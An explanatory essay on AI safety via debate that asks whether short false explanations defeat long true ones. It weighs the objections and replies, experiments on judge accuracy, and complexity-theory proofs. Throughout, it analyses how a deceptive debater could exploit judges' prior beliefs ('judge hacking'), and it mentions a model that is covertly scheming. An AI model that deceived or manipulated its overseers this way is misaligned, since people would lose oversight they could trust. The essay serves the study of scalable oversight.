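# Do simple false explanations beat complex true ones in debate?

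## The debate game and the charge that short falsehoods win it

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue over a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the system the judge prefers gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It rests on the hope that, in argument in general, a liar who faces a competent opponent will usually get caught. Critics respond that in public life, a false explanation that fits into a sentence often beats a true one that takes a chapter.

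The proposal starts from a limit on human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labeling a picture, and a system can learn by imitating them. They cannot perform other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can still score the results. Some answers, however, have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out a flaw, but the alleged flaw may not be real, and then someone has to point that out too. Irving and colleagues treat debate as the natural end of this regress: the two sides keep criticizing each other's arguments until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) give much the same reason in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Once AI systems match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, people may struggle to judge what the systems do, and an equally strong system could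 find the faults for them.

### The rules

In its basic form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. Each debater tries to maximize its own probability of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

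The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The debate is mainly a training method. After training, a user can stop at the second step and take the answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali at first because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska, until the second debater mentions an expedited service that takes two weeks. The debate continues until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The debaters never compare the beaches or the temperatures. A debater who drops Alaska partway through and proposes Hawaii loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

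All the points and counterpoints that bear on a question make up its debate tree, and a single debate follows one path down it. The tree may be far too large for anyone to read, but the judge can still learn something from the path because each debater has a strong incentive to steer it toward the opponent's weakest point. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a superhuman program's move is good, but can watch the program and a second copy of it play out the game, each making the best replies it can find, and then count the score. The judge therefore never needs to learn the whole explanation of the true answer, and the critics' examples challenge this part of the design.

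The fifth step makes debate a zero-sum game. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a game of this type to train a Google model on mathematics problems, with one copy of the model writing a solution and another attacking it. A weaker model votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. (The rewards add up to one instead of zero, which doesn't change the best strategies.) Irving and colleagues advise against rewarding both debaters for behaving honestly, because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance. Two debaters could settle on lies that sound consistent and both be rewarded.

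### The central claim

The debate proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. They also hope that training by self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, would get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting debaters would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. They write that whether the claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical matter.

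Their own evidence in 2018 was slight. Two programs, one of them lying, saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a small image classifier, which acted as judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen in debate when the liar had to name its false digit at the start. The figure dropped to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the classifier made any wrong guess. Nothing in this game resembles an explanation, short or long, but the gap between the last two figures suggests that a falsehood is easier to beat once its defender has to say exactly what it is.

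Irving and colleagues raised a version of the critics' worry themselves. Suppose a debater opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. The correct reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, a habit psychologists call belief bias. The remedies proposed in 2018 included taking a majority vote among several judges, training judges, and identifying the kinds of question people judge badly so as not to use debate for them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call the danger "judge hacking", a newer term that covers any case where debaters learn to exploit the judge's prior beliefs and biases.

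Each debater in this game picks its own answer, unlike a lawyer or a student at a debating tournament, who has to defend an assigned side. Irving and colleagues count this in the game's favor, since no player earns a reward specifically for fooling the judge. But a debater can also pick a falsehood whenever it expects the falsehood to win.

### Consultancy and judge accuracy

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a comparison condition called consultancy to test whether an opponent helps the judge. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge asks questions. The adviser defends the right answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser scores 50%.

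Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce whatever they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not its answers are true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the term "consultancy" to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as in ordinary chatbot use, although a real chatbot may well be right more than half the time.

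Debate experiments usually measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the true answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters, most of them members of a university debate team, had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. The judge saw only their arguments and some short quotations from the text. Judge accuracy was 84% after debates and 74% after consultancies. Because the stories were fiction, judges started with almost no opinion, and in 91% of debates their initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55%. This makes the measurement clean, but it also removes the judge's prior beliefs, which are largely what the worry about seductive falsehoods concerns.

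When judges already have opinions, their accuracy after a debate is hard to interpret without knowing their answers beforehand, because a judge who ends up right may have been right all along. Carro and colleagues therefore ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, and arrange the groups so that about half the judges start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one.

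### The charge

Two posts from 2022 press the objection with everyday examples. Marius Hobbhahn wrote the first in May as his project for a course on AI safety, and Eli Tyre wrote the second in September. Both are listed on the *Debate (AI safety technique)* index page of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place.

Hobbhahn examined six assumptions that debate seemed to him to depend on. One was that the true concept is easier to explain than a flawed simple one. He doubted this and gave four counterexamples: rent control solves the housing crisis, tariffs benefit the economy of the country that imposes them, immigrants steal jobs, and autocrats act the way they do simply because they are evil. Each claim takes one sentence to state, but a listener needs some economics, some history, or some understanding of people's incentives to see why it is wrong.

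Hobbhahn first thought of picking smart judges, but he did not think that would be enough. Even the smartest people alive probably hold many beliefs that seem obvious but will turn out to be false, and the background needed to correct one may take too long to explain when the false explanation is so short. Because a debater's goal is to win, it will likely choose the simple falsehood.

Tyre, summarizing a conversation with John Wentworth, used an argument for the minimum wage as an example. The argument is that many people work hard for barely enough to live on, which seems inhumane, so the law should guarantee everyone a fair wage. Tyre wrote that showing what is wrong with this argument requires explaining supply and demand and then showing that they apply to this case, and that a compelling version might fill a slim textbook. He allowed in a footnote that more sophisticated arguments for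 a minimum wage may succeed. Economists could reject one or two of these examples without weakening the charge much, because it requires only that some pairs of this kind exist and that a debater can find them.

Tyre also offered a mechanism. An argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and a longer argument gives an opponent more steps to attack. A debater who needs an economics textbook to make the case therefore gives an opponent much more to nitpick than one who defends a one-sentence claim. Tyre thought this pointed toward a systematic advantage for the dishonest side, but he did not think it settled the matter, since a debate that keeps returning to the liveliest point of dispute might track the truth better than newspapers and social media do.

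Another part of his argument does not depend on length. A sufficiently skilled debater will make whichever argument is most likely to win, and so will exploit any gap between what is true and what persuades the judge. On this view, more capable debaters would not help, because they would only be better at finding those gaps.

### What "simple" can mean

These arguments conflate several properties of a claim. One is brevity. The claim that rent control cures high rents is brief, but so are many claims that would persuade nobody. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics: the free functor from sets to groups is unique. That claim is brief and true, but most judges would not know what to make of it.

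The rent control claim is more familiar than the functor claim because it fits what the judge already believes about landlords and prices. Familiarity can help a false claim even when it is no shorter than the true one. Carro and colleagues include supersonic flight among their topics. A judge who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will more readily accept that American policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research than that it constrained an existing market. The two statements are about equally long, but the judge's starting belief favors the false one.

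A falsehood that is short to state can still take a long time to defend. In an informal game that Irving and colleagues tried, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who cannot see it. "It's a dog" is as short as "it's a cat". But suppose the honest player points to a small rectangle and says that its center is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, and says that it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that there should then be more green above or below it, and there is none. The liar has to invent a new explanation each time the claim is challenged.

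Hobbhahn's four examples are short to state and familiar to many judges, but they may still take long to defend, and the defense is what matters in a debate. The central claim is about how hard it is to lie compared with refuting a lie, whereas Hobbhahn compared explaining a falsehood with explaining the truth. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pressed this difference in his reply to Hobbhahn. Tyre's point about weak steps tries to connect the two comparisons by arguing that a long true case is also harder to defend.

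### What the evidence has to settle

Much of the research on this charge covers only what judges prefer when no opponent is present. This includes studies of which explanations people like, as well as consultancy. If people lean strongly toward simple falsehoods in this condition, the liar starts the debate ahead but could still lose.

Comparing debate with consultancy does not quite isolate the effect of rebuttal, because a debate judge both hears a case for each answer and hears each side respond to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the two with a condition called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser has seen what the other wrote. Whatever debate adds beyond double consultancy comes from rebuttal. The 84% and 74% that Michael and colleagues report are for debate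 and ordinary consultancy, so some of the ten-point difference may come from the judge hearing a case for each answer.

Most experiments, including the one with handwritten digits, assign each debater a side instead of letting it choose. Irving and colleagues thought this acceptable because, if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well would become honest. That inference is sound when the honest player always wins. But if the judge is 84% accurate, the liar wins on 16% of the questions, and a debater that could predict which ones would lie on those and tell the truth on the rest. The average accuracy over many questions could therefore look reassuring even if the liar won every rent-control case.

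*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) comes closer to testing the charge with open debate, in which one debater argues for its own choice of answer. But the experimenters assign that debater the answer the same model would give if simply asked the question, which is presumably its best guess at the truth. The charge concerns a debater that chooses the answer it expects to win.

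The rules let both debaters give the same answer, so both might choose the popular falsehood, and the judge would then hear no rebuttal of it. Either debater could expose the falsehood instead, but one that cares only about winning will do so only if it expects to convince the judge.

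## The argument over whether an opponent can expose a simple falsehood

A debater's chance of convincing the judge that a popular claim is false depends largely on how much the refutation has to contain. Tyre assumed that it needs more or less the whole true explanation, which for the minimum wage meant a slim textbook. Shah, in his reply to Hobbhahn, argued that showing one consequence of the claim to be false can be enough. Nobody ran an experiment, and Tyre wrote that he had thought about debate for only a few minutes, while Hobbhahn put about five hours into his post. The arguments therefore depend entirely on whether each step of the reasoning holds.

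### The weakest step of a long explanation

Tyre holds that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. If so, an extra step can weaken an argument but never strengthen it. An honest debater who needs 20 steps gives a liar 20 places to attack, while a liar who needs only one step can be attacked in only one place.

Suppose all 20 steps are true, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking wrong to the judge. The chance that at least one step looks wrong is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and an opponent who can find that step will attack it. A one-step explanation would give the opponent an opening only 5% of the time.

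The 64% figure assumes that the steps are independent, which they rarely are. Many steps in a housing textbook rely on the claim that higher prices lead people to build more, so a judge who doubts that claim will doubt those steps too. If the 20 steps always looked right or wrong together, the opponent would have a step to attack in 5% of cases, the same as for a single step. The honest debater can also answer objections. If an answer would clear up three quarters of the steps that look wrong, each step has a 1.25% chance of still looking wrong afterwards, and an opponent who can tell which steps those are will find one about 22% of the time.

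A larger problem is that Tyre counts the steps of the true explanation but treats the falsehood as a single step. A claim that takes one sentence to state can have dozens of consequences, and an opponent can attack any of them. If the falsehood has 20 consequences and the judge has an independent 10% chance of recognizing each one as false, there is about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that the judge would recognize at least one. These numbers are invented, and a judge who shares the mistaken belief behind the claim may resist all 20 at once. But the same arithmetic puts any claim under attack at a disadvantage, however short it is.

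### Shah's reply

Shah's answer to Hobbhahn was that the opponent doesn't have to explain the truth. The opponent tells the judge that the claim is a false simplification and names one thing that follows from it and is wrong. The first debater can then do one of four things:

1. deny that the consequence follows from the claim;
2. accept that it follows and argue that it is true;
3. admit that the explanation was too simple, but argue that the correct explanation leads to the same answer;
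4. concede the debate.

The first two replies replace a broad dispute with a narrower one, and the opponent can attack those replies in the same way. Shah thinks of debate as a test of one expert's claim. A second, equally capable expert, who wants only to beat the first, looks for a problem with the claim. If the second expert can't show the judge a problem, the judge has a reason to believe the claim without having seen most of the support for it.

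Hobbhahn objected that some claims have several necessary parts. He imagined a time traveler from 2022 who tells a person in 1800 that he played the video game Fortnite that day. The traveler has to show both that such a game is possible and that he plausibly played it, so the opponent can win by defeating either part. Shah replied that the opponent gets only one line of attack. It has to pick the part that looks weaker, and if it loses there, it can't switch to the other. Shah added that the judge should be instructed to rule against an opponent that tries to switch.

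The judge in this case never learns why the second part is true, only that a capable opponent preferred to attack the first, which suggests that the second would have been harder to attack. The debaters in Shah's example also don't have to explain all of electricity to the person from 1800, since the dispute might come down to whether two balloons rubbed on hair push each other apart. Irving and colleagues use a proof from complexity theory to support the idea of following a single path.

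The rule against switching gives the honest debater only limited help. The 64% above already assumes a single attack, aimed at a step that looks wrong. The rule does stop an opponent from attacking all 20 steps in turn until the judge gets tired or suspicious. It also puts an opponent at a disadvantage if they can't predict which steps will look wrong to the judge, since a randomly chosen step does so only 5% of the time. More capable debaters will presumably predict this better.

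Shah also assumes that the opponent is as able as the liar. Irving states this condition more strictly in forum comments. He thinks a debater shouldn't be able to hide anything from an opponent that is a similar model and can read its reasoning or context. If the debater is much stronger than its opponent, or a very different model, he expects it to find arguments that only it can handle.

### A debate about rent control

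In an invented city, 90,000 households have homes and 10,000 have no home of their own. The judge asks whether capping rents would solve the housing shortage. The first debater says yes, because landlords charge more than people can pay. The judge, who rents an apartment, finds this convincing.

Without mentioning supply and demand, the opponent says that solving the shortage would mean the 10,000 households move into homes, and that a cap on rents doesn't build any.

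The first debater may deny that this follows, saying that solving the shortage means making homes affordable and that it never claimed everyone would get one. The opponent can reply that 10,000 households without a home are what people mean by a shortage. The judge can settle this dispute because they know what the question meant. If the question was about high rents, the first debater wins, and perhaps it should, since a cap by definition holds down the rents it covers.

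The first debater may instead argue that the consequence is true. It may say that landlords are keeping apartments empty while they wait for richer tenants, and that the 10,000 households can move in once a cap removes the reason to wait. The opponent points out that this would take 10,000 empty apartments and that the city's register lists 2,000. The debate has now narrowed from housing policy to a number that the judge can look up. The first debater can still claim that the register misses most empty apartments, but then the debate is about how the city counts them.

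In the third reply, the first debater grants that a cap adds no homes but argues that the city should cap rents anyway, to protect tenants while builders catch up. This doesn't help if the judge asked whether a cap would solve the shortage, as this one did, because the first debater has just admitted that it wouldn't. If the judge had asked whether the city should have rent control, the opponent would have removed only one bad reason for saying yes. Yes might still be the right answer for other reasons, which only studies of real cities can test.

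The last possibility is that the first debater concedes. The judge then rejects the popular claim after two short statements, despite knowing no economics.

The honest debater does well here because the claim has a consequence that anyone can count. Hobbhahn's example about autocrats is harder for the honest debater. The opponent might say that if rulers did terrible things simply because they were evil, they would treat their generals as badly as they treat dissidents, but in fact they pay their generals well. The first debater then answers that evil people can also be clever. A claim this vague has few definite consequences that the opponent can use against it. Similarly, in the handwritten-digit game, the classifier did worse when the liar didn't have to name a digit.

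### When the true answer is under attack

In the rent-control debate, the honest debater can attack throughout because the question has a yes-or-no answer, and to defend "no" it only has to find fault with "yes". Suppose the judge instead asks what would end the city's housing shortage. The honest debater now needs its own answer, and says the city should allow more building. The other debater replies that a developer built an apartment tower on Mill Street two years ago and rents there went up.

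That takes one sentence, may well be accurate, and looks like a refutation. The honest debater can use the first of Shah's four replies and deny that more building must lower the rent on every street where it happens. This reply is correct, but it may sound like an excuse unless the judge also sees that rents might have risen faster without the tower and that the people who moved into it left homes empty elsewhere. Tyre and Shah reach opposite conclusions partly because Tyre pictures the true explanation under attack, as it is here, while Shah pictures the false one. The basic rules of debate let the debaters fight over which claim the judge examines, so a liar with a good short attack will try to keep the discussion on Mill Street.

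Another difficulty is that both answers could be wrong when the question isn't yes-or-no. An opponent who shows that rent control won't end the shortage hasn't shown that more building will. A judge who votes for whichever answer seems more likely overall may give the refutation little credit, so Shah's procedure needs a judge who will rule against a refuted claim even while doubting the alternative.

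The rule of one attack also suits some kinds of support better than others. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that debate treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which one false step defeats the conclusion. Many conclusions rest instead on a collection of uncertain findings, which often share assumptions. Their example is ten research papers that each suggest an AI model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but it is much higher if all ten depend on the same doubtful theory of how models behave, even though no single paper contains a mistake.

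The same problem would arise if the honest debater cited ten studies of housing construction and the opponent discredited one. If that counts as a win for the opponent, the honest debater loses despite having a true conclusion and nine other studies. If it doesn't, a liar can cite ten weak studies for a false conclusion and survive an attack on any one of them. The opponent's best option is to attack an assumption that all ten share, but then the judge has to estimate how much the conclusion depended on it, and the dispute is no longer a simple factual one. Bowkis and colleagues don't think any existing version of debate handles this well.

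### A judge who stops too early

Hobbhahn's next example was a world in which accepted physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The honest debater has to persuade the judge that accepted physics is wrong and then teach a replacement. The liar can argue from the physics the judge already knows, and will sound more sensible for a long time. The liar wins if the judge reaches a verdict before the replacement starts to make sense.

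Shah agreed that a short debate on this question would reward deception. He saw it as a case where the central claim of debate is false, and he had never argued that debate would find the truth in such cases. But he objected to Hobbhahn's original wording, that debate assumes the AI is not deceptive. The central claim is a narrower assumption, which he found much more plausible.

Hobbhahn later decided that the physics example was weaker than he had thought. The honest debater can start by repeatedly pointing out things that accepted physics gets wrong, then gradually introduce the new theory to explain those failures. He came to agree that the central claim decides whether debate works. He also came to believe that refuting a lie is often much easier than he had first assumed, because the refuter only needs to expose a large enough flaw.

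The history of physics supports him only in part. Bowkis and colleagues say physicists abandoned the luminiferous aether, the medium they had believed light waves traveled through in the 19th century, only because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The experiments exposed the problem 18 years before Einstein provided a replacement, and the people judging the theory were experts. A debate judge has one advantage over them, because the rules can require a verdict against a refuted theory before anyone has a better one.

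In a forum discussion about judges who hold a mistaken theory, Irving made the related suggestion that debaters could argue about where the old theory stops being reliable. Newton's physics, for instance, works well within the range of speeds and sizes at which people have tested it, and a judge can understand that a question falls outside that range without learning relativity. Irving acknowledged that the judge would then know not to trust the old answer but couldn't use the new one. He thought this might be good enough unless people need the new theory to stay safe, for example because rival AI systems are using it.

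### Refutations the judge cannot follow

All of this holds only if the judge understands the refutation. Hobbhahn asked Shah whether anyone could teach quantum physics to a dog. Shah thought it might be possible over a billion years, if the dog first learned language and logic, but he agreed that debate with dogs as judges would fail. He believes people have passed a threshold that dogs haven't reached, and that a person with enough time could follow an explanation of anything. In his view, this means a debate tree exists for any such explanation, and the debate has to follow only one path through it.

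Years later, a reader of their exchange pointed out that the judge still has to understand the statements along the path. Mathematical objects called schemes, for example, take a long time to explain to anyone who hasn't learned the ideas they build on. If a refutation mentions a scheme, a shorter path doesn't help a judge who doesn't know what a scheme is. The reader hoped that most difficult concepts have what programmers call an interface. A debater could then tell the judge that a particular scheme has a certain property, and the judge could use that property without knowing anything else about schemes.

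In the Mill Street example, the honest debater has to explain what rents would have been without the tower. A judge who finds that too abstract might still accept a comparison between streets that got a tower and similar streets that didn't. But the liar can answer that the streets were never similar, because developers choose streets where rents are already climbing. The objection is sensible, and explaining how a careful study handles it takes some statistics. The comparison therefore helps the judge only until someone disputes that the streets were similar, and a liar who gets only one attack has good reason to use it there.

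With very capable systems, the judge may not be able to check the property either. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some arguments about advanced AI could depend on concepts people don't have, or on patterns a system has learned from more data than anyone could read.

One reader of Tyre's post proposed that judges reject any proposal they find too complex and keep asking for simpler ones until they understand what they are choosing. This may be a reasonable precaution when choosing among plans of action, but in a debate about why rents are high, it would let the one-sentence explanation win.

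### Biased judges and the market analogy

Hobbhahn accepted Shah's reply for judges who mean well and have a clear incentive to get the answer right, as the people checking an AI system presumably would, but he found it less plausible for the general public. He also wasn't sure that debate would always end at the most rational answer, and guessed that he and Shah disagreed about how biased even the smartest and best-intentioned judges are. Shah thought it was not obvious whether judges would make the right call when they heard a good explanation.

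Tyre raised the same doubt with an analogy from economics. In an efficient market, competition brings the price of a good to the cost of producing one more unit. If buyers always expect three times as much enjoyment from a lollipop as they will actually get, they buy more lollipops than they would if they knew themselves better, and producers make more to meet the demand. The price still settles at the cost of production, so the market works perfectly but produces too many lollipops. In this analogy, debaters compete to supply whatever argument the judge finds most persuasive, and if the judge is biased, that argument may be false.

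The analogy leaves out rebuttal. A debater can win by telling the judge what is wrong with the other side's argument, but lollipop makers don't earn money by telling customers that lollipops are disappointing. A bias can therefore decide a debate only if it still sways the judge after the rebuttal. Tyre allowed for this in his conclusion, writing that debate is fully reliable only if a judge is never more receptive to a false argument than to the correct reply. From what he knew of human psychology, he doubted that exceptions were rare enough to ignore.

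Irving treats this as a serious problem too. Even if people could examine every branch of a debate tree, rather than only the path the debaters chose, a systematic bias could still lead them to the wrong answer, so better training of the debaters would not fix it. He is particularly concerned about using debate to check AI safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. Buhl and colleagues likewise list good human input among the things debate needs to succeed.

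*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a partial remedy. It assumes that judges are wrong about only a small share of questions, say 1%, although nobody knows which. The remedy lets the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on up to that share of questions. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited ability, a claim then wins only if some argument for it would hold up even with 1% of the judge's answers wrong.

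It is hard to decide what the 1% should be a share of. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer almost every debate into that 1%. UK AISI raises this problem itself. A commenter added that the attacker could use the whole 1% on the few questions that matter to the claim at hand, in which case many true claims would also lose.

### When the liar always has another answer

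Shah's reply works only if the liar eventually runs out of things to say. He discussed this at length in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. That post is built on the assumption that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge why it is bad, and that bad defeaters have defeaters too. The reasoning is that it's hard to say what would make an argument bad if nobody could ever explain the fault.

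The judge in the post makes mistakes but can correct them. In one example, the judge has to approve a delivery route and accepts any route that the AI describes as "peaceful" or "democratic" without checking the distance. The judge will notice the mistake if somebody explains it, but may also believe a false rebuttal of a good argument. A liar in a zero-sum debate therefore has no reason to concede, because conceding guarantees a loss, while another convincing reply might go unanswered.

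The post's solution was to change the scoring. Each convincing rebuttal would earn one point and take two from the other debater, and a debater who conceded would neither gain nor lose points. If the chance of a convincing answer to a rebuttal is p, the rebuttal is worth 1 − 2p points on average, so it gains points only when p is below one half. This was meant to keep liars quiet, because they would expect a convincing answer.

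Shah pointed out that honest debaters might keep quiet for the same reason. If one debater opens with a lie, the other might concede immediately, expecting any rebuttal to be met with a convincing lie. The post's author agreed that this was a serious flaw. The post also gives a rough estimate that, in general, its scoring would require the easiest lie to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. An average advantage for the truth is not enough, because a debater trying to win will choose the easiest lie it can find.

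Shah then described a worst case, in which every argument, true or false, has a reply that convinces the judge. No scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can then make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing the players can observe distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. But if the dishonest side runs out of convincing lies before the debate reaches its length limit, the honest side gets the last word and wins. The author still hoped that honest refutations would be easier to find during training, even if a clever enough opponent could always answer them.

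In the rent-control debate, when the opponent cited the register of empty apartments, the liar replied that the city had missed most of them. If the opponent then produces electricity records that show no hidden vacancies, the liar can say that landlords leave the lights on in empty apartments. The opponent wins if the judge stops believing these answers before the debate ends.

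## Proofs that a short debate can settle a long explanation

A liar who always has another excuse, as in the dispute over the empty apartments, may never reach a point the judge can check. This can't happen in the idealized debate that Irving and colleagues analyzed, because each exchange fixes one more part of the dispute and the judge can settle whatever remains at the end. They proved that such a debate can decide questions whose full explanation would be far too long for anyone to read.

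### What a judge can check with help

The proof comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P, such as whether a given number is prime. If one debater can give the judge evidence, the judge can also settle the questions in NP, where a right answer may be hard to find but is easy to check. For example, a very large sudoku may take ages to fill in, but a finished grid is quick to check.

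An opponent lets the judge settle a claim without seeing a full proof. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that her chess move leaves the other, Bob, without a good reply. To prove this outright, she would have to go through every reply. In a debate, Bob plays the best reply he can find. If it fails, a judge who trusts Bob's ability can conclude that the others would fail too. Irving and colleagues write such a claim as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's, and H is the judge's final check. This means that Alice can make some statement x such that the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies.

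Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. The theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play by both debaters produces the right answer. Most of the proof is the textbook result that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of this alternating kind, which Alice and Bob take turns filling in.

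### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting the primes below a large number. Suppose the range is only 0 to 15, which contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says there are seven. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven. She says four from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob points to the second half, and Alice must split it in the same way.

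| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

After four splits, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5 and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the extra prime in a different factor, but some factor has to contain it, and Bob can challenge that one. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

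The judge did a few additions and tested one number. Each doubling of the range adds one split. For numbers up to 100 binary digits long, the debate takes 100 splits, while the best exact method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly a quadrillion steps (2^50).

The judge doesn't need to read most of what the debaters write. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs it used. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to find the step and three to check it. If a true explanation were a thousand times longer than a false one, the judge would have to read only about ten more bits. This result also requires debaters with unlimited ability.

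### Why explanations get long

Irving and colleagues think long arguments are usually long only because they branch. A case for building more homes might cover land prices, construction costs, and what happens to the older apartments people leave behind. The debate tree contains all of these, but the debate follows only the branch the opponent considers weakest. Shah relied on this feature in his reply to Hobbhahn.

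Some explanations are more like a chain, where each step depends on the one before. Irving and colleagues would restructure these like the prime-counting game. The debater states what the first half of the chain establishes, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. Repeating this on the disputed half reduces a 20-step explanation to a single step in at most five rounds.

They don't survey real arguments to support the word "usually". Halving a chain also requires a midpoint that the debater can state to the judge. In prime counting the midpoint is a number, but halfway through an economics textbook it might be the claim that the quantity supplied at the capped price is less than the quantity demanded. A judge who hasn't read the first half may not know what either quantity means.

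Irving and colleagues hope a judge can sometimes settle a debate without understanding what the statements mean. In their example, Alice claims that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. After many exchanges, the debaters agree on three statements: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that she is wrong. Alice can't switch to another lemma, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

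### A judge who already has an opinion

It helps that this judge has no opinion about functors, because knowing nothing about a subject may be safer than believing something false about it. A debate about rent control might end with an inference of the same kind: a shortage ends only if there are more homes or fewer households, a cap on rents changes neither, and therefore a cap doesn't end the shortage. The conclusion follows, but a judge who is sure that caps work may reject it anyway. This is called belief bias, and it interferes with the task that the debate leaves to the judge.

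The theorem avoids this problem because the mathematician chooses the judge. For prime counting, the judge is a program that correctly tests whether a number is prime. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but they acknowledge that people may fall below that threshold.

A judge who is very rarely wrong can still fall below that threshold. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 127, which contains 31 primes, and the judge is right about every number except 91, which the judge believes is prime. This is an easy mistake, since 91 is 7 times 13 and not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Alice says there are 32 primes and always puts the extra one in the half that contains 91. Bob correctly points to the false count at each of seven splits, the debate arrives at 91, and the judge rules for Alice. Alice can win this way every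 time, because if Bob pointed anywhere else, he would be disputing a true count.

In a real debate, Bob could take one more turn and ask the judge to multiply 7 by 13. This would save him only if the judge trusts multiplication more than the original belief. In a debate about rent control, the judge may hold the mistaken belief more firmly than anything Bob can appeal to.

UK AISI's 2025 remedy for systematic human error would also solve Bob's problem. If he may overrule the judge on 1% of the 128 numbers, he can change one answer, and he will choose 91. But a dishonest Bob could use the same right against an honest Alice by denying that 97 is prime, so nobody could successfully defend an exact count. The remedy therefore works only for conclusions that would hold even if a few answers were wrong, such as that fewer than 40 of the numbers are prime.

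Buhl and colleagues require good human input, but each proof starts from the judge's answers, so evidence that the input is good would have to come from outside the proofs.

Irving and colleagues discuss several findings about when people reason with less bias. In one study, people scored higher on science tests when instructions directed them toward knowledge rather than belief. Results on time pressure conflict, and one experiment found, surprisingly, that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias. None of these studies involved a debater trying to make the bias worse. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters to try to influence belief bias, which would help the honest debater only if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

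They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after every statement, because a debate isn't working if the judge still keeps changing their mind at the end. This would detect a liar who keeps finding new excuses, but not a judge who believed the popular falsehood from the start and never moved, since that debate would look settled.

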